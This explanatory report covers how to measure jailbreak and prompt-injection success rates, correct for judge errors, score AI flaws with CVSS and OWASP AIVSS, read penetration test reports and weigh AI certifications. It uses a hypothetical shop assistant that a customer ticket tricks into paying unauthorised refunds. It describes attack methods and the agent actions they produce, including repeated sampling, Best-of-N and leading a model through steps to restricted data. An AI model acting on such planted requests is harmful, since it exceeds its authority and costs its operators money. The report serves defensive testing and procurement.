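*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of figure matters in jailbreaking research. The developers of Generation Exploitation reported a success rate of 89% for their method, against 31% for an older one. But the new method had 392 attempts at each harmful request, while the older one had only one. With 392 attempts, even an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 98% of cases.

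Chouldechova and colleagues also reran an experiment on Llama 2, an older Meta model. An earlier study had sent the model 160 supposedly harmful requests, once each and without disguise, and reported that 31% succeeded. When the team sampled 50 replies to each request, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in the earlier study had reached 88%, so repetition did almost as well. The comparison is approximate because the rerun used a different judge.

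A further experiment shows why the average success rate per attempt is not enough. Making the model's replies more random left that rate at about 20%, except at the most extreme settings, but raised the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts. Some requests that the model had almost always refused now succeeded occasionally, which was often enough to produce a success within 49 attempts.

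### What zero successes can show

Suppose an attack's true success rate is p. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above the bound, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes.

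| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 8,000 | 0.04% |

A single failed attempt is therefore consistent with almost any success rate. Some analysts prefer a two-sided interval. If all n attempts fail, its upper end is about 3.7/n, or 0.4% for Peters-Gill and colleagues' 949 unsuccessful runs against GPT-5.5.

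The bound applies only to attempts like the ones in the test. The shop's 8,000 attempts contain just 40 different attacks, and the rest are changes of route, changes of wording and repeats. If none succeeds, the shop can be confident that an attempt drawn at random from this set will succeed less than 0.04% of the time. For a 41st attack, the sample is only the 40 attacks, so the upper bound rises to about 7%. Even this assumes that the testers drew their attacks at random from everything attackers might try, which is impossible because some of those attacks don't exist yet.

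Real attackers also learn from failed attempts. A customer can read the assistant's reply, reword the ticket and try again, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. The 63% figure is then too low, though it is too high for someone who keeps sending a ticket that the assistant always handles correctly. Testers can measure what learning adds by giving a person or an attacking program a fixed number of attempts, such as 100 per goal, and counting how many goals the attacker reaches. The result depends on that attacker's skill.

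### How judge errors distort a low rate

The judge is the rule, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Suppose 2% of the shop's attempts truly succeed. The judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

reported rate = 0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%

The judge flags 536 of 8,000 attempts as successful, but only 144 of those flags (27%) are correct. Its error rate is low for both successful and failed attempts, but so many attempts fail that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber the real successes. If half of all attempts succeeded, 95% of the same judge's flags would be correct. Judge errors therefore distort the results most when an application is well defended.

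The shop can reverse the formula to estimate the true rate, but small mistakes about the judge can change the estimate a lot. If the shop believes the false alarm rate is 6% when it is really 5%, its estimate falls from 2% to 0.8%.

A judge's errors can also make two equally safe applications look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time on two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet it reports success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it raises more false alarms on the first and misses more successful attacks on the second.

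Counting success within k attempts increases the effect of false alarms. If the judge flags 5% of harmless replies at random, an application that never fails still has a 92% chance of at least one flag in 50 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in results for Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. On one model, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful of the attacks tested, but it ranked last after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

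Researchers compared four judge models' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would score 50%, the judges did only slightly better than guessing on average. One judge correctly judged 45% of one model's replies to undisguised harmful requests and 58% of another's. Combining the judges' verdicts did not reliably correct the errors, because the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

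This was a hard test for the judges because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The test also covered harmful text, not improper refunds or leaked data. The results are strong evidence against trusting a judge's flags without checking them, but they don't show that judges are wrong about half of all replies.

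*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, used a judge that performed better. In 500 hand-checked samples, the judge caught 183 of 186 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for instance by explaining why the request was dangerous. At these error rates, even this judge would flag about 15% of replies as unsafe if only 2% were.

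Payment records settle most refund cases, so the judge's errors matter mainly for replies such as unauthorised promises. If the judge flags 536 replies, a person spending a minute on each can review them in about nine hours. Finding the 16 successes that the judge missed is harder, because they are among 7,464 unflagged attempts. A random sample of 300 unflagged attempts has about an even chance of including none of the 16.

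### What CVSS captures and misses

A success rate shows how often an attack works, but not how much harm it does. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the security industry's standard method, scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The base score combines how easily someone can exploit the flaw with its effect on confidentiality, integrity (whether data and actions remain correct) and availability. Version 4.0 scores effects on the vulnerable system separately from effects on other systems, which is useful for agents because their tools access other systems. Scores below 4.0 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical.

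*Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) explains that CVSS works for ordinary software flaws because their impact is stable and objectively measurable. But an AI agent can produce harmful output while the system remains technically secure. If the shop's assistant insults a customer, for example, no data leaks and nothing stops working, so CVSS has little to score. The base score also has no field for a success rate or a sum of money.

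Suppose a tester finds that a ticket can make the assistant refund a customer's own order after the 30-day period, because the refund code doesn't check the purchase date. The attack works in 12 of 50 attempts. The attacker needs only an internet connection and an ordinary customer account, and nobody else has to do anything. The refund has a low impact on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability. If the payment records count as part of the vulnerable system, the CVSS 4.0 base score is 5.3 (Medium).

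### What OWASP's AI scoring system adds

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do, because an agent can turn a modest flaw into a serious one. For example, a flaw that exposes a database is worse if the agent can also interpret the results and email them to a competitor. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March.

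The assessor gives each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1. The shop's assistant might score as follows.

| Factor | The shop's assistant | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Issues refunds without human approval | 1 |
| Tools | Can read and write, within narrow limits | 0.5 |
| Natural language | A ticket's wording can trigger a tool call | 1 |
| Context | Uses the order record and retrieved passages | 0.5 |
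| Non-determinism | Replies vary, but code limits the actions | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Logs show the tool calls but not the reasons for them | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Resolved tickets stay in the document store | 1 |
| Changing identity, other agents, self-modification | None of these | 0 for each |

The total is 5 out of 10. The formula applies that share to the gap between the CVSS score and 10, then multiplies by 0.97 because a working demonstration of the attack exists:

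increase = (10 − 5.3) × 5/10 × 0.97 = 2.28

AIVSS score = (5.3 + 2.28) × 1.0 = 7.6

The final 1.0 is the default mitigation factor, which assumes weak or no protection. AIVSS therefore rates the finding High, although CVSS rates it Medium.

Medium seems more accurate for this finding. The shop can lose at most 50 dollars per order, and customers can use the attack only on their own orders. The AIVSS score includes the assistant's long-term storage of tickets, which plays no part in the attack. OWASP gives irrelevant capabilities a zero in several of its worked examples, and giving the storage a zero here lowers the score to 7.1. If the assessor also treats the 50-dollar limit as partial mitigation, the mitigation factor drops to 0.83 and the score to 5.9, which is Medium. But the limit was already one reason for rating the impact low, so this may count it twice.

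AIVSS is more informative for flaws that the agent's powers make worse. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant, which then gives inaccurate results. This flaw scores 2.1 under CVSS and 7.1 under AIVSS. For such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before trying to patch the underlying flaw.

AIVSS also separates serious risks less clearly than CVSS does. CVSS spreads OWASP's ten worked examples over all four bands, from Low to Critical, while AIVSS rates three of them High and seven Critical. The AIVSS ratings are high partly because the examples illustrate OWASP's ten core risks for agents and assume no effective mitigation. A company that scored its own findings the same way could still have a long list of urgent problems and little help in ordering them.

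Neither score would change if the refund attack worked in 1 of 50 attempts instead of 12 of 50. AIVSS has a factor for non-determinism, but more variable behaviour raises the score even when it makes a particular attack less reliable. The testers should therefore report the success rate next to the severity. They should also note whether the harm is reversible. The OWASP AI Exchange includes reversibility in its severity criteria for agents, but it is not one of the ten AIVSS factors.

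### How Microsoft classifies AI flaws

Some large vendors rate severity in broad classes instead of using a formula. Microsoft introduced its classes for AI in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (August 2023). It rates prompt injection as Critical if an attacker can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something, the rating drops one class to Important. EchoLeak fits the description of a Critical flaw.

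For some flaws, the severity depends on how confidential the data is. Microsoft rates extracting other users' confidential inputs as Important, but working out whether a particular confidential record was in the training data as only Moderate. It doesn't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability. It handles harmful content, such as hate speech, separately, and decides whether a report is in scope without giving it a severity.

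Microsoft always prioritizes fixing flaws classed as Important or Critical in its online services. In a Copilot bug bounty that ran in February and March 2026, it paid only for flaws in these two classes, at 250 to 30,000 dollars per qualifying report. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that it was keeping its criteria for now, even though researchers were finding flaws faster.

The shop's late refund fits neither of the two prompt injection classes, because the customer doesn't steal another user's data or act on another user's behalf. Microsoft wrote the scheme to protect the users of its own products, but here the victim is the company running the assistant. If the shop used these classes, it would need to add one for its own financial losses. Under Microsoft's scheme, a stored ticket that made the assistant send Tom's address to a stranger during an ordinary conversation would be Critical.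 That rating matches the shop's priorities better than a score that rates both the refund and the address leak as High.

### Are decimal scores too precise?

Critics object that formulas like AIVSS treat ranks as if they were measurements. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, the documentation of a tool for ranking AI systems, points out that CVSS scores are ordered labels, so the step from 2 to 5 is not the same size as the one from 4 to 7. The tool therefore sorts and groups scores but does no arithmetic with them. The AIVSS formula, by contrast, subtracts the CVSS score from 10, multiplies the difference and adds the result to the CVSS score. The objection is stronger for AI applications because the inputs include judgements about behaviour that varies from run to run.

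OWASP accepts much of this. It tells assessors not to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. It replied that the decimals result from the calculation and do not mean that one finding is measurably riskier than another. The project is also working on a decision-tree method, in which assessors would answer a series of questions to decide what to fix.

The band still depends on the disputed arithmetic, since the reply addresses only how people should read the score. The shop's refund finding moved between High and Medium because of two debatable choices. OWASP also describes the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, as provisional until companies supply data from real use.

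Still, a published formula lets the shop see which choices caused the change. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, OWASP's guide for buyers warns against scores from suppliers who don't explain how they calculate severity or how to reproduce the results. An AIVSS score avoids the first problem if the testers report all the inputs, and a buyer who disagrees with an input can change it and recalculate the score. For the late refund, adding the missing date check would probably take less time than agreeing on a score.

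## What should a penetration test report show a buyer?

Suppose the kitchen shop starts selling its assistant to other retailers, and a chain of garden centres wants to buy it. The chain would connect the assistant to its customers' orders and let it issue refunds with the chain's money. Before signing, the chain asks to see the penetration test results.

The purchasing department would use those results to decide whether to buy and which repairs to require in the contract, while the security reviewers would use them to decide which data and tools to connect. The chain's auditors would check whether it follows its own rules for assessing suppliers, and its insurer may want to estimate what an incident would cost. According to NeuralTrust, OWASP's red teaming manual calls for results that executives, engineers and compliance staff can all understand.

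In *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that 86% of organisations use suppliers' tools without evidence that anyone has tested the tools' security, although three quarters see third-party software as one of their main risks. The figures come from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests and would benefit if more buyers asked for them.

### What buyers' questionnaires ask

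Large buyers often begin with a standard questionnaire. Universities can use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Tool (HECVAT), which UpGuard (2025) describes as a template for asking how cloud services handle security and data protection. According to the anonymous reference site stateofai.pages.dev, HECVAT 4 has 32 AI questions, and two other questionnaires also have AI sections, SIG from the organisation Shared Assessments and AI-CAIQ from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

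According to the same site, a supplier needs an estimated 20 to 40 hours to complete one questionnaire by hand, and most AI suppliers can't answer the most important questions, about the origin of training data, defences against prompt injection and records of model versions. These are rough estimates from an unnamed author, but the concern about version records is reasonable, since a supplier that doesn't know which model version it runs can't know whether its test results still apply.

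Some organisations put similar questions to their own developers. The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions* follows the OWASP list. The document refers readers to version 1.1 of the list, which belongs to the 2023 edition, but uses the 2025 identifier for prompt injection. Anyone who answers such questions by category number should state the edition.

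A questionnaire collects the supplier's own statements. If the chain asks whether the shop tests for prompt injection, the shop can truthfully answer yes whether it has made one attempt or 8,000. The chain would learn more by asking which model version the testers attacked, which version is live today and how many serious findings remain open. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Revamping Third Party Vendor Assessments for the Age of Large Language Models* recommends hiring penetration testers with LLM expertise, which a buyer might do when the supplier provides little evidence.

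### The full report, the summary and the letter

A supplier may offer any of three documents about the same test.

| Document | What the chain usually learns | What the chain can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | Each finding, with evidence and recommended repairs | Anything outside the scope, unless the testers list it |
| Customer summary | The scope, the dates and the number of findings at each severity | How the attacks worked, how often they succeeded and whether the ratings were fair |
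| Letter of attestation | Who tested which system, and when | The findings, often including how many there were |

Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2026) is closer to a letter of attestation than its title suggests. According to its description, it covers only the tests performed and their scope, with no details of vulnerabilities. For the repair process, Salesforce refers customers to its SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's assessment of the company's controls. Together, the two documents can show a buyer that a test took place and that Salesforce has a process for handling findings, but neither is meant to show whether a particular flaw in an AI feature is still open.

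Suppliers have a good reason to withhold the full report, because it contains working attacks and one careless buyer could expose every other customer. The shop could let the chain's security reviewers read it under a confidentiality agreement once the developers have fixed the serious findings, or it could remove the attack text, which a buyer needs least. A letter alone is enough for a tool that drafts advertising slogans, but not for one that can spend the chain's money.

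The chain also has to check whether the document describes a penetration test or AI red teaming. HackerOne's *H1 LLM Application Pentest* shows that some companies sell the two separately. The assistant could pass a penetration test and still insult customers. HackerOne's penetration testing method has 89 test cases, but some may not apply to this application and others may need access that the testers didn't have, so a report should state how many they ran.

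### What a useful report contains

The buyer first needs to know whether the testers attacked the product it is buying. The report should give the exact versions of the model, application and system prompt, and list the connected tools and their permissions. Suppose the testers examined an assistant with a refund limit of 50 dollars, but the buyer wants a limit of 200 dollars and plans to add its own documents. The results for the refund code may still apply, but those for document search may not, because the buyer's documents have different authors and access rules.

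The report should also list the entry points that the testers used and the categories they didn't test. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends setting minimum coverage in advance, including which layers to test, how thoroughly and with how many attacks. If the shop and its testers agree on 40 attacks by four routes and the report covers only three, the chain can see that the fourth, delivery notes, is missing. Without the agreed minimum, the chain would have no reason to suspect that a route was missing.

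The report should show how many times each attack was tried, how many attempts succeeded, and evidence that the successes were real. The best evidence is a record from outside the model, such as a payment or a database query, with a time that matches the attempt. ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time* reports that AI-based testing tools have produced invented vulnerabilities and exploits, which make users doubt the tools' genuine findings too. Automated tools also miss real flaws. In a survey for Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026*, 78% of security teams said they had experienced this, though Cobalt sells testing by people and the figure doesn't show how often tools miss flaws.

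A tester has to know the company's rules to describe how a fault affects the business. The respondents in ITPro's article named business logic as the biggest limitation of AI testing tools, and one gave the example of a discount coupon that should work only once per customer. A second discount looks like any other transaction in the payment system. The tester also has to know how much money is involved to explain why the fault is worth fixing.

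Finally, the report should state what happened after the test. The general procedure in the OWASP AI Exchange includes repairs, an estimate of the remaining risk and a retest. According to NeuralTrust, OWASP's new manual adds a way to detect each confirmed attack, so that the staff who monitor the live application are alerted if someone tries it again.

A report on an AI application is more useful if it states which changes would make its results out of date. Many reports carry only a date, and buyers often treat them as valid for a year, but the shop could change its model the day after the test. The results for the refund code hold until someone changes that code or its permissions, while the results for the assistant's replies also expire when the model, the system prompt or the documents change.

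### One finding, written badly and well

The invented entries below show the difference using the late refund from the scoring example, in which a customer's ticket leads the assistant to refund an order after the 30-day period.

| Part of the entry | Weak version | Useful version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Prompt injection in AI chatbot | A ticket can obtain a refund after the 30-day period |
| Tested system | The shop's chatbot | Application 2.3 in staging, model version of 4 May, 50-dollar refund limit, no human approval |
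| Entry point | Not stated | New ticket from an ordinary customer account |
| Result | "Successfully exploited" | Payment in 12 of 50 attempts |
| Evidence | Screenshot of a reply that promises a refund | 12 test payments, each with a matching tool call in the log |
| Business effect | "Financial and reputational damage" | Up to 50 dollars for each of the customer's own expired orders, no access to other customers' orders |
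| Severity | High | Medium (CVSS 4.0 base score of 5.3) |
| Repair | "Strengthen the system prompt" | Version 2.4 checks the purchase date in the refund code |
| Retest | None | The refund tool pays on day 30 and refuses on day 31, and 50 repeated attempts produce no payment |
| Remaining risk | Not stated | The assistant still promises the refund in 9 of the 50 repeated attempts |
| Expiry | After 12 months | Payment result: a change to the refund code or its permissions. Promises: also a change of model, prompt or documents |

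The screenshot in the weak version shows a promise of a refund but no evidence that it was paid. The recommended fix is also wrong, because the refund code would still issue a payment whenever the model called it.

In the useful version, the direct test of the refund tool matters more than the 50 repeated attempts. The 50 failed attempts alone would be consistent with an attack that still works almost 6% of the time. The direct test shows that ordinary code now blocks the payment, whatever request the model sends.

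The retest also shows that the repair didn't stop the assistant from promising late refunds. After the Air Canada case, the chain may worry about having to honour those promises. The chain can require the shop to send a separate confirmation of every real offer, or it can accept the risk. With only the weak version, the chain would not have known it had this decision to make.

The chain can also recalculate the business effect for its own settings. If 300 customers had each used the attack on one order before the repair, at the full limit of 50 dollars, the shop would have lost 15,000 dollars. With a 200-dollar limit, the chain would have lost 60,000 dollars.

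The anonymised case studies in Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) fall between these two versions. In one, a tool for analysing financial data refused direct requests for restricted information, but a tester obtained it by leading the model through intermediate steps. Cobalt describes the application, the effect and the recommended repairs, including narrower permissions for the tools, but doesn't state how many attempts the tester needed or whether a retest confirmed the repair. Published case studies normally omit these details, but a buyer should expect them in the original report.

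### What tests find and how much gets fixed

In Cobalt's 2025 report, 32% of the findings from its LLM tests were serious (high or critical risk), and customers had fixed only 21% of those. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, worked with Cobalt and analysed its data for the *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026). The serious share of LLM findings was again 32%, compared with 12% across all types of penetration test. Customers had fixed 38% of the serious LLM findings, which was an increase but still the lowest share for any type of test. A typical organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk findings overall.

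The 32% is a share of findings, so it doesn't mean that a third of LLM applications have a serious flaw. An application with 12 serious findings out of 100 scores lower (12%) than one with one serious finding out of three (33%), even though it has far more to repair. The two years' figures probably share many of the same tests, because the 2025 report used LLM tests from 2022 to 2025 and the 2026 analysis covers five years. Some of the rise from 21% to 38% could come from customers fixing old findings.

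The 2026 analysis covers more than 16,500 penetration tests at nearly 3,000 organisations, but these include every type of test. Cobalt's 2025 report doesn't give the number of LLM tests. It does list the most common findings from LLM tests in 2024:

| Finding | Share of LLM test findings in 2024 |
|---|---|
| SQL injection | 19.4% |
| Insecure output handling | 14.5% |
| Prompt injection | 11.5% |
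| Stored cross-site scripting (a planted script that runs in other users' browsers) | 9.7% |
| Model denial of service | 5.5% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4.2% |
| Overreliance | 2.4% |

The smallest total that fits all seven percentages is 165 findings. The real total could be larger, but if it was 165, the testers found SQL injection 32 times and prompt injection 19 times. A few badly built applications could have produced that difference, so the order of the list is uncertain. But SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting, both ordinary web flaws, together make up 29% of the findings, and a tester who only sent prompts to a model would probably miss most of them.

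In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, its chief technology officer, Gunter Ollman, says so many serious findings stay open mainly because of faults in the models themselves, which customers often can't fix directly. This is plausible for companies that rent their models, though they can often limit the harm without changing the model, as the shop did by checking the purchase date. Cobalt's 2025 report also attributes the open findings to a lack of expertise and to pressure to launch quickly, which leads some companies to accept the risk. The published figures don't separate findings that customers couldn't fix from those they chose to leave.

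Repair times can also mislead a buyer. In the 2025 report, customers took an average of 19 days to fix a serious LLM finding, the shortest time for any type of test. That average covers only the findings they fixed, which Cobalt suspects were the easy ones. A supplier that fixes two flaws in ten days each and leaves eight open can truthfully advertise an average repair time of ten days.

A manager's assurance is also weak evidence. In the 2026 survey, 57% of top executives thought their organisation consistently met its deadlines for repairs, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. If the shop's director writes that all serious findings have been dealt with, the chain should ask for the retest results, because "dealt with" can include deciding to do nothing.

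### OWASP's criteria for choosing a tester

The quality of the report depends on who did the testing. OWASP (2026) published its Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling on 4 February to help companies choose both firms that test AI applications and tools that automate the tests.

The criteria separate simple systems, such as chatbots, internal assistants and applications with document search, from advanced systems that call tools, connect through MCP or coordinate several agents. According to Help Net Security, testers of simple systems should be able to hold long hostile conversations, adopt different personas and attack the document search. Testers of advanced systems also need to check whether an ordinary user's agent can reach an administrator's tools, and whether planted instructions persist in memory between sessions.

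OWASP's green flags for a tester include attacks over several messages that others can reproduce, new findings from tests written for the application, and reports that connect technical failures to business effects. People should verify every high-severity finding. The red flags include a stock collection of jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and tests that examine only the model's replies. A tester who examined only the replies would have missed the shop's late refund whenever the assistant paid it without mentioning it.

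The recommended metrics also depend on the system. For simple systems they include the success rate of jailbreaks, the share of attacks that get past guardrails, the frequency of hallucinations and the severity of leaks, and for advanced systems the rate of unsafe tool calls and how often one agent's corrupted content affects another. The rate of unsafe tool calls would suit the shop's assistant, but the chain would need to know whether the testers measured it over ordinary conversations or deliberate attacks, because one unsafe call in 1,000 ordinary conversations is much more worrying than one in 1,000 attacks.

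The German security firm usd, which sells penetration tests, raises three objections in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026). One is that the division into simple and advanced systems is too broad, because even a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. The shop's assistant, for example, looks like a customer service chatbot but pays out money, so a buyer who classified it by its appearance would ask for too little testing.

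The firm also thinks the criteria give automated tools too much prominence. The criteria do require people to check serious findings, so this is mainly a disagreement about emphasis, and usd has an interest in selling its experts' time. In its third and stronger objection, usd says testers should examine the whole system, including websites, permissions and supporting services. A narrower test could miss flaws like the many SQL injection vulnerabilities Cobalt found.

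Companies that sell security testing, including Akto, SPLX and Synack, also help pay for the OWASP project behind the criteria. OWASP charges sponsors between 7,500 and 35,000 dollars a year and promises in *Become A Sponsor* to put their logo in each document the project produces. Vendors contribute to the content as well. For example, the appendix of the red teaming manual includes a jailbreaking technique that NeuralTrust developed.

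None of this shows that a sponsor influenced the criteria, and a buyer can check for most of the green flags by reading a sample report. But some demands, such as integration with the customer's build pipeline, favour companies with a software platform. A small firm might lack that integration and still find more flaws. The chain could treat it as a convenience and insist on the demands that affect the evidence, such as logs detailed enough to replay an attack step by step.

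Under OWASP's criteria, testers should also explain how long they keep prompts and results, who can read them, how they separate one customer's data from another's, and whether any outside model provider receives the data. If testers use an outside model to write attacks and judge replies, its provider may receive the customer's system prompt, its tool descriptions and a record of every attack that worked. For sensitive systems, OWASP suggests tools that run on the customer's own computers.

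## Which certificates, standards and laws call for such tests?

The garden centre chain may ask the kitchen shop for certificates as well as a test report. Certificates are easy to compare, and many buyers already require them. But the most common ones cover how a company manages its security, and an auditor can issue them without attacking the company's AI application.

### What SOC 2 and the two ISO certificates attest

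A SOC 2 report contains a service company's description of its own controls and an independent accountant's opinion on them, under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over several months. At the shop, the auditor might check that former employees lose their access and that someone approves each change to the refund code.

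ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate shows that an auditor found that the company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling risks meet the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 does the same for managing AI. According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, it covers policies, documentation and management reviews, with yearly checks and renewal every three years.

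Suppose the shop holds all three, and its assistant still has the late refund flaw. The SOC 2 auditor sees that a second developer approved the refund code. The ISO/IEC 27001 auditor sees that the shop has listed prompt injection as a risk and put someone in charge of it. The ISO/IEC 42001 auditor sees that the shop has assessed how the assistant could affect customers. All three findings are correct, but none of the auditors had to test the assistant by sending it a ticket, so it still pays out in 12 of 50 attempts.

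The documents behind the certificates can still contain useful evidence. If the shop names a quarterly prompt injection test as one of its SOC 2 controls, the auditor will check whether the test took place. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* tell auditors to check whether SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 reports covered AI-specific risks, and to look for red teaming or penetration tests by independent specialists. The chain can do the same, and should also read the scope, since a certificate for the shop's warehouse software doesn't cover the assistant.

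### What AIUC-1 requires testers to examine

AIUC-1 is a private standard for certifying AI agents themselves. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a start-up that sells certification, testing and insurance for agents. It announced 15 million dollars of funding in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that its policies cover losses of up to 50 million dollars.

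AIUC attached the standard's text to its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard's 15 July release has 51 requirements in six domains: 8 for data and privacy, 10 for security, 12 for safety, 4 for reliability, 15 for accountability and 2 for harm to society. Limebear counts 130 controls under these requirements, half mandatory and half dependent on what the agent does.

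Eight of the requirements call for tests.

| Requirement | What the test covers | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| B001 | Hostile inputs and prompt injection | Third parties, according to the requirement's title | At least every quarter |
| B004 | Probing and scraping of the agent's public interfaces | Not specified | Not specified |
| C002 | The risks of a new system or an important change | The company itself | Before deployment |
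| C010, C011, C012 | Harmful replies, replies outside the agent's purpose, and other serious risks that the company has defined | Expert third parties | At least every 3 months |
| D002 | Hallucinations | Expert third parties | At least every 3 months |
| D004 | Tool calls that take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or exceed the agent's purpose | Expert third parties | At least every 3 months |

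AIUC gives red teaming, jailbreaking and simulated malicious tool calls as examples of tests for B001, and expects the company to record its test cases and assign someone to fix each problem. The requirements and controls set no minimum number of attack attempts and no maximum attack success rate, so two agents could hold the same certificate after very different tests.

Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a certified voice AI company, and reports that the company's agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category. If every attack in a category failed and the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of similar attacks would be about 0.7%. Limebear doesn't say how many attacks succeeded, so a buyer would have to ask.

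A changed application can be in use for months before outsiders test it. C002 applies to changes that need formal approval, and AIUC's examples include choosing a different model, rewriting much of the system prompt and removing a guardrail. If the shop switched to a new model the day after its quarterly outside test, its own staff would have to test it before release, but outsiders might not attack it for another three months.

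AIUC illustrates the standard with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company shows that the agent can use only approved tools, that code limits the rate or value of transactions, and that a log records each tool call. An outside tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control. This test resembles the shop's own refund test and would probably have exposed the missing date check if the shop had told the testers about the 30-day rule.

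### Who audits, who tests and who issues the certificate

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes a process that takes most organisations four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards, help the company close them, and then attack the agent. An outside auditor reviews the evidence. Sigman works for Schellman, the first auditing firm that AIUC accredited.

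BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* states that BSI, a British standards and certification company, audits only operational controls, meaning governance, policies and processes. Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that AIUC issues it after reviewing the auditor's material. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the certificate lasts 12 months, and a company must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it.

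Buyers can now find some certified companies in the STAR registry (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), a public list of cloud and AI suppliers' security documents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which runs the registry, announced on 30 June that certificate holders already listed there could add an AIUC-1 trustmark. The trustmark makes the certificate easier to find but involves no further test. The Alliance contributed to the standard, so its recognition is not independent.

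### The case for AIUC-1, and Zeltser's questions

Of these four schemes, only AIUC-1 always includes attacks on the agent. Quarterly tests also suit applications whose models and prompts change often, because testers can find a fault that appears in May without waiting for an audit the following January. A small supplier could use one set of tests to answer questions from many buyers.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser accepts that a report under the standard is useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls. He thinks AIUC-1's eventual value will depend on its structure, governance and market acceptance.

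The first structural concern is scope. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which agent to certify. The shop could submit an assistant that only looks up orders and leave out the version that issues refunds. AIUC proposed an agent definition to the Financial Stability Board, so it could presumably add one to its own standard. Until then, Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

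The supplier also chooses and pays its auditor. Auditing firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged trust in SOC reports. Limebear presents speed as an advantage of AIUC-1. An Italian property website that built its voice agent on ElevenLabs' platform obtained a certificate in four weeks, and its engineers spent less than two hours configuring the tests. ElevenLabs may have done most of the work beforehand, or the tests may have been light, and only the test records could show which.

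Zeltser's most serious concern is governance, because AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

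Certifiers of AI management systems work under a stricter rule. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, includes the ISO/IEC 42006 requirement that they give no company-specific consultancy. AIUC's staff, by contrast, help a company fix its weaknesses and then test the result. The separate auditor only partly offsets this, because it reviews documents and relies on AIUC to run the attacks.

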